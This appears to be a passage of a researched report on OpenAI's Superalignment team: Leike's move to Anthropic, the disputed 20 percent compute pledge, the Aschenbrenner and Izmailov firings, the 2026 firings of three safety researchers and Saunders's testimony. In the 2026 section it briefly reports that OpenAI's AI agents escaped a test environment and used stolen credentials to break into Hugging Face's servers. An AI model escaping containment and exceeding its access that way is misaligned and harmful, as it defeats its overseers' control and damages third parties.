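Leike announced on May 28 that he had joined Anthropic. Mobile World Live notes that OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee, led by Altman, on the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic* describes Anthropic as probably OpenAI's strongest competitor apart from Google. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic after objecting to OpenAI's more commercial direction following Microsoft's involvement in 2019, a complaint much like Leike's.

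Leike said he was excited to "continue the superalignment mission", according to Fortune (2024). His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which is very nearly the plan that OpenAI had announced in July 2023. A later version of his website lists the same aims and adds robustness to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. He took the programme with him almost unchanged, which suggests he had not lost faith in the research itself and fits his account that he left because OpenAI was no longer a good place to do it.

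Joining Anthropic also gave Leike a stake in how the two companies compare. Fortune suggested that growing distrust of Altman and OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to recruit, and hiring a former OpenAI safety chief is good publicity for a company that presents itself as the more careful one. Leike posted the thread eleven days before the move was announced. It isn't known whether he had already agreed to join, so a sceptical reader may want to give the thread slightly less weight. Anything he says about OpenAI while working at Anthropic deserves more scepticism than the thread does.

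Leike has since made no widely known statement, in an interview, a post or a court paper, naming the decisions or figures behind his thread. The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Musk v. Altman, in Oakland in April and May 2026 would have been an obvious occasion for one. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) does not name him among the witnesses, and the former employee whose testimony about safety The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported was Rosie Campbell. Lawyers may still have questioned Leike under oath before the trial, but no such deposition has become part of the public argument over the team.

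## The promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power

In his resignation thread, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, but he gave no amounts. Four days later, on May 21, 2024, Fortune published Kahn's report that OpenAI had never given the team the 20 percent of its computing power it had promised. Although the promise included a number, it is only a little easier to check than a complaint about priorities, because OpenAI worded it so loosely that careful readers could disagree by a factor of four or more about how much computing power it meant.

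### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI made the pledge twice in its July 2023 announcement. At the top, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Further down, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for solving the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said it expected "many teams to contribute" to that work. The two versions leave room for disagreement about what the 20 percent is a share of, when OpenAI would provide it and who would get it.

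The share is the clearest part of the pledge. "To date" limits it to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so anything the company bought later doesn't count. Leike told AXRP that "secured" meant everything OpenAI then had access to or had put in purchase orders for. Journalists still described the share differently. The Decoder wrote of 20 percent of "today's secured computing power." The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years," which could make the pledge grow with every new purchase. Kahn called it a fifth of the "then-available" resources, which seems to leave out the chips on order.

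OpenAI gave no schedule. "Over the next four years" could mean that it would reserve a fifth of those chips for the whole period or provide a fixed total by July 2027. When AXRP's host asked whether the proportion would hold as OpenAI acquired more compute, Leike said it depended on how things went. He said the team might need much less than its share, or might need a lot more and "have to go back and ask for more."

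It is also unclear whether OpenAI promised the compute to the team or to the problem. "This effort" could mean either, but the longer version mentions only the problem. Weeks later, in an August 2023 interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested to Leike that his team might have about the most compute per person. Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team." For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was good at scaling up might then use much of the compute to run it.

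Leike and Sutskever are the announcement's two listed authors, so they bear some responsibility for its loose wording, but they could not decide by themselves how much compute their team received.

Leike told AXRP that OpenAI chose 20 percent because the figure had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. If it had been much larger, he said, people would have doubted that OpenAI could keep its word and still train the most advanced models. He called the pledge the largest single investment in alignment to date and thought it might exceed all the others combined. One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in more capable models even faster. Leike didn't say whether it was, but replied that the right comparison was with other spending on alignment.

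### The pledge in numbers

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team what schedule OpenAI planned for providing the compute. It could have been "20% each year for four years," "5% a year for four years," or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

In this comparison, 100 units is the amount of work that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 can do in a year.

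| Schedule | Each of years 1 to 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of OpenAI's compute in year 4, if capacity doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1 to 2 | 14 to 17 | 20 | About 2% |

Reserving a fifth of the chips for four years therefore takes four times as much computing as providing a fifth of one year's total. Even the generous schedule could not have started at 20 units if some of the chips were still on order in July 2023.

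The last column is an illustration that assumes capacity doubles each year, which is not an estimate of OpenAI's real growth. If total capacity is 100 units in the first year, it reaches 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. Five units a year would fall from 5 percent of the company's compute to 2.5, then 1.25, then about 0.6. Over the four years OpenAI would have 1,500 units, and a fixed total of 20 would be just over 1 percent of them. A pledge of a fifth of everything OpenAI acquired over the period would have been 300 units, fifteen times as much.

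Providing most of the compute at the end fits the team's research plan quite well, though it may look like a legalistic reading of the pledge. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was "really ready to just be run at scale." He told AXRP that the team had roughly two years to solve the research problems, after which he hoped the remaining work would be mostly engineering. Running the automated alignment researcher would use the most compute, and nobody had built it yet. He described the pledge as an assurance that the compute would be available when the team needed it.

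So a small budget in the first year would not have surprised anyone who knew the plan, but the plan doesn't explain why OpenAI would refuse compute the team was already asking for.

### How the team asked for computing power

According to Kahn, OpenAI budgeted compute for each team and reassessed the budget every quarter. Between budget rounds, researchers with new projects could request flex compute, extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models.

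Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team received far less than 20 percent in the regular budget, and that senior people routinely rejected its requests for computing power beyond that budget. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

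In this account, OpenAI never set the promised compute aside. The team had to request its share every quarter through the regular budget, and one source said the company had no clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The sources said Sutskever was the only team member with enough political capital to argue for the compute successfully, and he had stopped working at OpenAI after the November 2023 board crisis.

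Leike had expected compute to be much easier to get. In August 2023, he told Wiblin that if the team had a good plan for using more than its 20 percent, it could make a really strong case for getting it. He said that if solving alignment only took asking around for more GPUs, "we've mostly won." According to Kahn, OpenAI was soon refusing the team's requests, even though the team had never come close to its 20 percent.

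The shortage affected the research programme's central idea, which Leike summed up for AXRP as turning compute into alignment. With more compute, the team could get better critiques for scalable oversight and use AI to examine a whole network instead of a small part. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team still did some research, including the weak-to-strong paper, but the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

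### How strong Fortune's evidence is

Kahn relied on about six anonymous sources, whom he described as familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Five also said access got worse after the board crisis. The remaining source disputed this and said the team had had these problems from the beginning.

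Both versions could be partly true if a bad situation got worse, but they suggest different causes. If the trouble began in November, the most likely explanation is that the team lost its protector, or that Sutskever's vote to fire Altman reduced goodwill toward it. If it began in July, OpenAI was already withholding compute while its chief scientist co-led the team and sat on the board, so the crisis can't be the main cause. Leike's phrase "over the past few months," written in May 2024, fits the majority's version slightly better. The five-to-one count is weak evidence, because colleagues who talk to each other tend to arrive at the same story.

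The biggest gap in Kahn's report is the lack of a figure for how much computing power the team received. A source would also need to know OpenAI's total, including chips on order, to calculate the team's share, and many researchers may not have known it. Uncertainty about the total would hardly matter if the team had 2 percent, but it would matter if the team had 12. Kahn also doesn't report how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other teams. If refusals were common everywhere, they would suggest that chips were scarce and be weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders cared little about this team, although the other teams had no public pledge behind them.

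Still, the central claim is probably true. Six people agreed on it, including one who disagreed with the others about the timing. They described a specific process and named two executives, so OpenAI could easily have rebutted the story if it was wrong. OpenAI knew how much compute the team had used and could have published the figure. It declined to engage, and when senators asked about the pledge two months later, it defended itself by describing the pledge differently.

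### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a US Senate letter (2024) dated July 22, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King asked Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources to research on AI safety," citing the original announcement and Kahn's article. If so, they wanted to know what steps OpenAI was taking, and if not, the actual percentage.

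The senators' wording made the question easier to answer. They replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which covers far more of the company's work, and asked for a percentage only if OpenAI said no.

Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI was still upholding the commitment. The next day Altman posted a similar statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces. Both statements differ from what OpenAI had written a year earlier.

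| | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | At least 20% | At least 20% |
| Share of what | Compute secured to date | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | "The computing resources" |
| Period | Four years | "Multi-year" | None given |
| Purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety across the company | Safety efforts across the company |

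Kwon kept the pledge's limit to compute OpenAI had already secured, but Altman left it out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) also omitted the limit, summarising Kwon's promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources. Anyone who read only Altman or Bloomberg would reasonably think the pledge covered a fifth of all the compute OpenAI runs. In the doubling example, that is 300 units, whereas Kwon's wording commits the company to as few as 20.

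Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to apply to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team." He was right that it didn't belong only to the Superalignment team. OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin much the same long before any public dispute.

But those teams were supposed to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI had kept separate from the safety of its current products. Leike told AXRP that aligning the current models had grown into a project of probably more than a hundred people, spread over many teams. If OpenAI counts the compute those people use, it could have met the pledge without giving the Superalignment team any more compute.

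In his passage on the pledge, Kwon did not say how much compute OpenAI had provided or which work counted towards the total. The 20 percent figure in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, from September 2026, refers to the computing power that monitoring requires, not to how much of the compute secured by July 2023 went to alignment research. OpenAI might be able to count some of that monitoring towards the pledge under Kwon's wording, but under the original wording it would have to argue that monitoring helps to solve superintelligence alignment.

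### Which readings fit the known facts

OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months into the four years. If it had promised 20 units a year, the team should have received around 17 by then, or perhaps somewhat fewer if some chips arrived late. Kahn's sources all contradict this.

On an even schedule of 5 units a year, the team should have received a little over 4 units by mid-May 2024, compared with 1 or 2 if most of the compute was to come at the end. The sources' statement that the team never got anything close to 20 percent is compatible with either schedule. If the pledge was a total for OpenAI to reach by July 2027, Fortune's headline that OpenAI "never delivered" therefore goes further than the reported facts. Only a figure for the team's actual use could show whether the company was on course.

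If OpenAI made the promise to the Superalignment team itself, it broke that promise under any of the three schedules. The team had received far less than 20 units when OpenAI closed it, and it could not receive the rest afterward.

If OpenAI promised the compute for work on aligning superintelligence, as the longer sentence in the announcement suggests and as Leike explained it, it had not yet broken the promise in May 2024. It could still provide the remaining compute to whoever took over the research, and it has until July 2027 to do so. Kwon's version, in which the promise covers safety work of every kind, is also consistent with the known facts. But outsiders cannot test it without a definition of safety work or a running total of the compute used for it.

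OpenAI's own words thus best fit a promise of a fixed amount of compute for superintelligence alignment, due in full by July 2027. This reading is fairly kind to the company, but it doesn't explain why it refused the team's requests. OpenAI had called this team its main research bet on the problem, and the team was asking for much less than the total. If the company was saving the compute for later, it could have told the team when to expect it, but according to Kahn's source, it never did.

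## The firings of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

A month before Leike resigned, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from the team to research on reasoning. The Information first reported the firings in April 2024, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, who said both men were fired for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they were accused of leaking. Hemmadi, who summarised the report for The Logic on April 12, got no immediate comment from OpenAI.

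Later accounts have added to this. Gizmodo credits The Information with reporting that both men leaked to journalists. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's complaint against him concerned a document he sent to outside researchers, and nobody has said publicly what Izmailov allegedly leaked or to whom.

The Information also called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever, and noted that these were among the first staffing changes to surface since Altman regained his board seat in March. Aschenbrenner's own statements give some support to the theory that he was fired in revenge for the November 2023 board crisis. Readers could easily assume the same of Izmailov, but there is no evidence for it in his case.

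### The memo and the document

Aschenbrenner gave his side in an interview of more than four hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on June 4, the same day as the Right to Warn letter. Patel refers to the departures of Sutskever and Leike as the previous week's news, so they had recorded it in late May. Aschenbrenner was 22 and had worked at OpenAI for less than a year. His account involves a security memo and a planning document, which are easy to confuse.

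Aschenbrenner wrote the security memo in 2023 for people inside the company, arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing key algorithmic secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A few colleagues and a couple of leaders read it, and most of them told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he calls a major security incident, so he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

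Within days Aschenbrenner learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy that he had shared the memo with the board, apparently because the board had then pressed them on security. The human resources department gave him a formal warning for sharing it. He says someone in the department told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

The planning document also dates from 2023. Aschenbrenner spent a day writing down ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and sent them to three outside researchers for feedback. He says he first checked the document for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still contained a link to internal slides that outsiders couldn't open. He also says OpenAI's staff routinely shared safety ideas with outside researchers.

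In the spring of 2024, a lawyer took him aside for a conversation that soon turned adversarial. The lawyer asked about:

- his views on AI progress and AGI
- how much security AGI called for
- whether the government should be involved
- whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company
- what he had done during the November 2023 board crisis

OpenAI then talked to a couple of his colleagues and searched his files and messages, where it found the planning document. It fired him and told employees that he had leaked information. When he pressed the company on what was confidential in the document, it cited a single line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

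Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also made smaller allegations. It accused him of being unforthcoming because he didn't at first remember who had received the document. It also objected to how he engaged on policy, citing conversations with outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, in which he had predicted that AGI would become a government project. He thought such conversations were well within OpenAI's norms.

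### When it happened

Aschenbrenner gives few dates, but his remarks allow a rough timeline.

| Approximate date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Between spring and summer 2023 | He joins OpenAI | He was just short of his equity "cliff", usually one year, when OpenAI fired him |
| 2023 | He writes the security memo | "Last year" |
| A few weeks later | The security incident; he sends the memo to board members | His account |
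| Days after that | Leadership objects, and he gets the formal warning | His account |
| About September 2023 | He writes the planning document | "A couple of months" after the team's launch, and over six months before the firing |
| November 2023 | He declines to sign the letter calling for Altman's return | Date of the board crisis |
| Around the turn of the year | OpenAI promotes him | "Just a few months before" the firing |
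| By April 12, 2024 | The lawyer's questions, the search and the dismissal | Press reports |

Several months therefore probably passed between the formal warning and the dismissal. The text of Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* shows this gap, but the headline does not. Zvi's summary lists the events without dates, so a quick reader could think that OpenAI rebuked Aschenbrenner and fired him within the same week. The "days" in the interview refer only to the time between his message to the board and the reaction to it. Zvi also writes that OpenAI did not respond to the memo, but Aschenbrenner remembers mostly favourable replies from the people he first showed it to.

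The interview does not establish whether the warning came before or after he shared the planning document. If it came before, OpenAI could argue that he had broken its rules again after being told to be careful. If it came after, the company was using a later warning to increase the penalty for something he had already done, which is harder to defend. It is also unclear whether the promotion followed the warning. If it did, that would suggest that the leadership's anger had faded, or at least that whoever approved the promotion did not share it.

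### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, and more than a week after the interview Zvi had seen no denial. OpenAI replied publicly in July, in a New York Times article about a security breach at the company. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's version of the article, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but "this did not lead to his separation." She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work, including his description of its security.

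| Claim | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI's public position | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fired him, giving leaking as the reason | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| He had raised security concerns internally | Yes | Yes, and it appreciated them | Agreed |
| He sent a planning document to three outsiders | Yes | No details given | He admits it |
| The document contained confidential information | No | Alleged leaking without describing the document | Disputed |
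| Staff routinely shared such documents | Yes | Not addressed | Only he asserts it |
| He got a formal warning for sending the memo to the board | Yes | Not addressed | Only he asserts it |
| A lawyer asked about his and his team's loyalty | Yes | Not addressed | Only he asserts it |
| The security memo contributed to the firing | Yes | No | Disputed |
| OpenAI's security was badly inadequate | Yes | No | Disputed |

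The most serious disagreement is about the memo, though the two sides may be closer than they seem. In his interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner called the memo "a major reason" for his firing and kept it separate from the leaking allegation. When Patel began to treat the message to the board as part of the alleged leak, Aschenbrenner corrected him, saying OpenAI had told him the earlier warning was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning." Many people have summarised him as saying that OpenAI fired him for the memo, and Goldman (2025) writes in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that Aschenbrenner considered it the real reason.

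Many employers do give a warning for the first offence and dismiss for the second. OpenAI could therefore say that Aschenbrenner's security concerns did not lead to his firing, and mean that the leak did, even if it would not have fired him without the earlier warning. Bourgeois's denial covers the concerns he raised but doesn't mention the warning, which by Aschenbrenner's account was for taking those concerns to the board.

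Patel suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. Companies expect a junior employee to talk to a manager before writing to directors. But Aschenbrenner had already shown the memo to people in leadership, and OpenAI's board was responsible for checking that the company kept to its mission. If the company punished him for telling directors about a security problem, the board's ability to oversee it depended on what executives chose to pass on. The directors who fired Altman in November had complained of much the same problem. The written warning is therefore the most important document in the dispute, and neither side has published it.

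The remark about racism is also hard to judge, because nobody outside the company knows what the memo recommended. The remark makes no sense if the memo only recommended better locks. But if it proposed stricter screening of Chinese employees, human resources had some legal reason to object, even if it worded the objection badly. The New York Times noted that federal and California law prevents OpenAI from barring people because of their nationality.

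### Was the planning document confidential?

Aschenbrenner defends the line about 2027–2028 by pointing to the Superalignment team's public four-year goal, which ran until July 2027. He adds that Altman says similar things in public all the time, and that Leike had mentioned the timeline on a podcast. Transformer's account of this argument attributes the four-year goal to a "Preparedness document", but the goal comes from the team's launch announcement.

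This defence is good but incomplete. A deadline for solving a research problem is different from a date by which the company expects to have AGI, and OpenAI's announcement had said it was unsure how fast the technology would advance. The other half of the disputed line, about not setting timelines for preparedness, has had much less attention, and both Transformer and Zvi leave it out. Depending on the wording, which isn't public, outsiders may have learned from the line that OpenAI expected AGI within about four years and had set no deadlines for getting ready. The lack of deadlines would be more embarrassing than the date, and it is the part a company would most plausibly call internal.

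As evidence that such sharing was normal, Aschenbrenner says the few dozen former colleagues he talked to after the firing all reacted with "that's insane." But they had heard only his version, and people tend to sympathise with a friend who has just lost a job. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI employee who criticised the Right to Warn letter, gives some independent support to Aschenbrenner's view that OpenAI's staff could talk to outsiders about AGI becoming a government project. In a post that Zvi reproduces, Achiam wrote that AI companies' leaders had always let staff discuss the risks of AGI openly, with "just one red line", which was sharing confidential information. By that account, if the document did contain something confidential, Aschenbrenner had crossed the one line everyone knew about.

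Aschenbrenner does not seem to have hidden anything, since he shared the document as a Google Doc from his OpenAI account, where the company could find it. But he decided for himself what counted as sensitive, and he doesn't say that he asked anyone to check.

### The breach of OpenAI's internal forum

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. According to two unnamed people familiar with the incident, executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual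 with no ties to a foreign government.

The article says Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach and had alluded to the breach on a podcast. Fortune (2024) wrote that the breach led him to send it. If so, the forum breach was the "major security incident" he mentioned in the interview. But the dates don't fit, because Aschenbrenner puts the incident a few weeks after he wrote the memo as an OpenAI employee, while OpenAI says it addressed the forum breach and told its board about it "before he joined the company."

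These were most likely two different incidents. Aschenbrenner was still short of his one-year equity cliff in April 2024, so he would have joined no earlier than about April 2023, which supports OpenAI's statement. Patel's transcript also has a footnote explaining that an item once linked at this point was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, though it doesn't identify the right one. Aschenbrenner may instead have learned late about the forum breach, or misremembered the order of events. But if there were two incidents, OpenAI's reply about the forum breach does not contradict his account of the memo, and the company had another serious security problem in 2023 that he has not described.

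The shorter version of the article, such as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), omits the sentence in which OpenAI says when it dealt with the breach, so its readers would not notice any of this.

The forum breach supports part of what Aschenbrenner said about security. An outside hacker obtained technical discussions that may have included the algorithmic secrets Aschenbrenner was worried about, but did not reach the model weights. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. His remark doesn't address Aschenbrenner's complaint that leaders called security their top priority but didn't pay for basic measures. William Saunders, another former member of the team, later criticised OpenAI's security before the Senate.

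### What his account adds about the team

If, as Aschenbrenner says, a lawyer asked whether the Superalignment team was loyal to the company, someone at OpenAI was treating the team as a possible source of opposition while Leike still led it. No other public testimony from that spring makes this suspicion so explicit. That suspicion would also help explain why most of Kahn's sources thought access to computing power got worse after the board crisis. But no second witness has confirmed that the lawyer asked the question, and a lawyer investigating a leak may ask about loyalty simply to find out whether someone had a motive.

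Aschenbrenner also said that he did not sign the employees' letter of November 2023, despite pressure, and that Leike was one of the two most senior people who didn't. By the Monday of the crisis he thought the board should probably resign because it had lost the employees' trust, but he disliked that the letter did not demand an independent board. Patel suggested that only about eight people had refused to sign, but 738 of 770 employees signed, so the number who didn't was closer to thirty.

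Aschenbrenner told Patel that there had been "a decision to not keep" the 20 percent pledge. He appears to be the first member of the team to say this under his own name, since Kahn's sources were anonymous and Leike did not mention the pledge in his thread. Aschenbrenner gave no figure and did not say who had made the decision. He raised the subject by referring to press reports, so his statement may be partly based on Kahn's article.

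He said OpenAI had used the pledge to recruit many of the team's members. He thought the company had fixed a share of its computing power in advance because a new product would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and that products did then take priority. He accepted that people could reasonably disagree about how much computing power the team should have had, but he objected that OpenAI had made a public promise and people had taken jobs because of it. That complaint still has force even if the pledge gave OpenAI until 2027 to provide the compute, as the lenient reading holds, since a recruit would hardly have expected the team to close after ten months.

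### His interests and his reputation

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before he would have earned his first equity. It still offered him the equity, which he valued at close to a million dollars, if he signed the exit agreement, but he refused. Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned, whereas Aschenbrenner's offer was closer to severance pay, and Aschenbrenner himself said that attaching conditions might be more acceptable in that case. Zvi suspects that OpenAI timed the firing to gain leverage over him, but the timing is the only evidence for this. Aschenbrenner gave up a lot of money to be able to tell this story, which people seldom do for a story they know to be false.

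He had other reasons to tell it, though. He gave the interview alongside the release of *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. In them he argued that AGI might arrive within a few years and that the United States had to stay ahead of China and protect its AI secrets. In the same interview he announced an investment firm built on those predictions. Goldman reports that by October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and held almost all of his net worth. Being fired for warning about Chinese spies would help him promote the essays more than being fired for carelessness with a document.

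Some former colleagues wondered whether he had been preparing the fund while still at OpenAI, because he launched it two months after the firing. Goldman presents this as speculation. Plans for a fund also can't explain the security memo, which Aschenbrenner says he wrote the year before and which OpenAI accepts as a sincere concern. The fund gives readers some reason to doubt how much weight he puts on the memo, but less reason to doubt that he wrote it.

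Former colleagues also disagree about what he was like to work with. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken up a stalled proposal to mark ChatGPT's output as machine-made and pushed it forward. A current OpenAI researcher recalled that he would "piss off the higher-ups, to a degree I found alarming." Aschenbrenner more or less concedes this, telling Patel that he had annoyed people, had not always been diplomatic about security, and had asked leaders whether OpenAI should build AGI infrastructure with authoritarian governments. He thought the company could reasonably have said that they no longer agreed and parted with him amicably. It is quite possible that OpenAI wanted him gone for being difficult, and that the planning document gave it an opportunity to fire him.

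Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party Aschenbrenner had told Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs OpenAI had. Two of them said they had overheard it themselves. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny this through spokespeople, and the firing was not about it. If the story is true, it would weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that he was careful with the planning document, but it wouldn't show that the document was confidential.

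### Izmailov's silence

Izmailov has made no known public statement about his dismissal. On his website, he writes that he worked at OpenAI on reasoning, contributed to its o1 models, and worked on weak-to-strong generalization in the Superalignment team under Jeff Wu, Leike and Sutskever. He doesn't mention how he left OpenAI. He then worked briefly at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, before becoming a researcher at Anthropic and an assistant professor at New York University. The outline of his January 2026 interview on The MAD Podcast, *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated*, lists segments on OpenAI's teams and on how its culture compares with Anthropic's, but none on the firing.

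Izmailov's silence is not an admission that he leaked anything. He may have signed an exit agreement, he is still bound by confidentiality like other former staff, and as an academic with a new job he has little to gain from reopening the matter. His silence does not support Aschenbrenner's account either, since Aschenbrenner spoke only of his own case. The assumption that the two firings had a common cause rests mainly on one source having described them together, and OpenAI may have accused the men of leaking the same thing or different things. Izmailov's firing is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI treated the Superalignment team, especially as he was by then working to make the company's models more capable.

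### The firings of October 2026

Two and a half years later, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, again over how they handled information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the dismissals on October 1. The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

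OpenAI had disclosed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an evaluation group, to investigate. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), carried by ABC News, Korbak said that OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the three researchers wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

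OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also answered their letter with an internal memo.

Much of this matches Aschenbrenner's case. The fired researchers say they removed the sensitive parts before sharing material with outside safety researchers. OpenAI alleges a breach but has not said publicly what the secret was, and it denies that anyone's views on safety played a part. The resemblance makes Aschenbrenner's account somewhat easier to believe, because it shows that OpenAI will fire safety staff over contact with outside researchers, and not only over leaks to the press or to competitors. It doesn't show that the company was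 using a pretext in either case. Strict enforcement of confidentiality rules would lead to the same two disputes, and safety researchers are unusually likely to break such rules because their work involves outsiders. OpenAI has not published how it treats other employees who share similar documents, which one would need to know to tell strict enforcement from a pretext.

The 2026 dispute should be easier to check because OpenAI chose METR as its investigator, and METR knows what Korbak told it. The three people who read Aschenbrenner's planning document could say whether it contained any secrets, but he did not name those readers.

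## William Saunders's interviews and Senate testimony

Aschenbrenner accused OpenAI of neglecting its security, and the company disagreed. William Saunders, another former member of the Superalignment team, made a similar charge under oath in September 2024, when he told a Senate subcommittee that hundreds of people at OpenAI could have stolen its best models. He had resigned about two months before OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, and by the time he testified he had also given interviews and written an essay about why he left. Saunders rarely gives dates or examples, so the value of his testimony depends heavily on what he was in a position to see.

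Saunders has a master's degree in computer science from the University of Waterloo and worked at Google and the research organisation Ought before joining OpenAI in 2021, according to METR's *William Saunders*. He first worked there on critiques, in which one language model points out another's mistakes. He then moved to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and developed a way for a language model to explain the internal features of other models. He later managed a group of four that released the "transformer debugger," an open-source tool for interpretability work. He therefore knew the team's research well, but he wasn't one of its leaders, and his job didn't cover security or product launches.

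### From "no comment" to a podcast

Saunders at first gave no reason for leaving. In May 2024, more than two months after resigning, he listed his projects and his leaving date in a post on LessWrong. He posted the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write. When a reader there asked why he had posted it, he replied, "No comment." Gizmodo's *William Saunders*, a short entry on his departure, still called his reasons unclear.

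The exit agreement explains only part of this silence. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay from August 2024, Saunders wrote that he had planned to go mostly quietly, to avoid causing problems for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. The agreement then "broke my trust completely." It gave him a reason to criticise OpenAI while also keeping him from doing so. It can't have been a reason for resigning, because he received it on his way out.

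On June 7, three days after Saunders signed the Right to Warn letter, the podcast Your Undivided Attention released an interview with him. The Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety, and the Right to Warn* (2024) introduced the interview as Saunders breaking his silence about what he had seen at OpenAI.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from the much larger body of information that companies call confidential. For example, if managers say openly at work that they don't care whether the company's AI makes fair decisions, an employee who repeats this outside reveals nothing about the technology but could still breach a confidentiality agreement. Saunders thought people should be able to disclose such things. His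 later testimony was consistent with this view, as he described weaknesses in OpenAI's security without explaining how anyone could have used them.

Saunders also complained that OpenAI had not said whether it would bar former employees who criticised it from ever selling their equity. If he still held equity, he was taking a financial risk by speaking.

### The Apollo programme and the Titanic

In July, Saunders told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI," he said, as quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*.

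The comparison is about preparing for failure. People called the Titanic unsinkable, and it carried too few lifeboats for everyone aboard. Apollo 13 went badly wrong too, but NASA had enough redundancy to adapt and bring the crew home. Saunders thought OpenAI was trying to change the world while its priorities at each release were "more like a product company." Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left* explains that, for Saunders, the equivalent of lifeboats would include delaying new models so researchers had time to assess the dangers.

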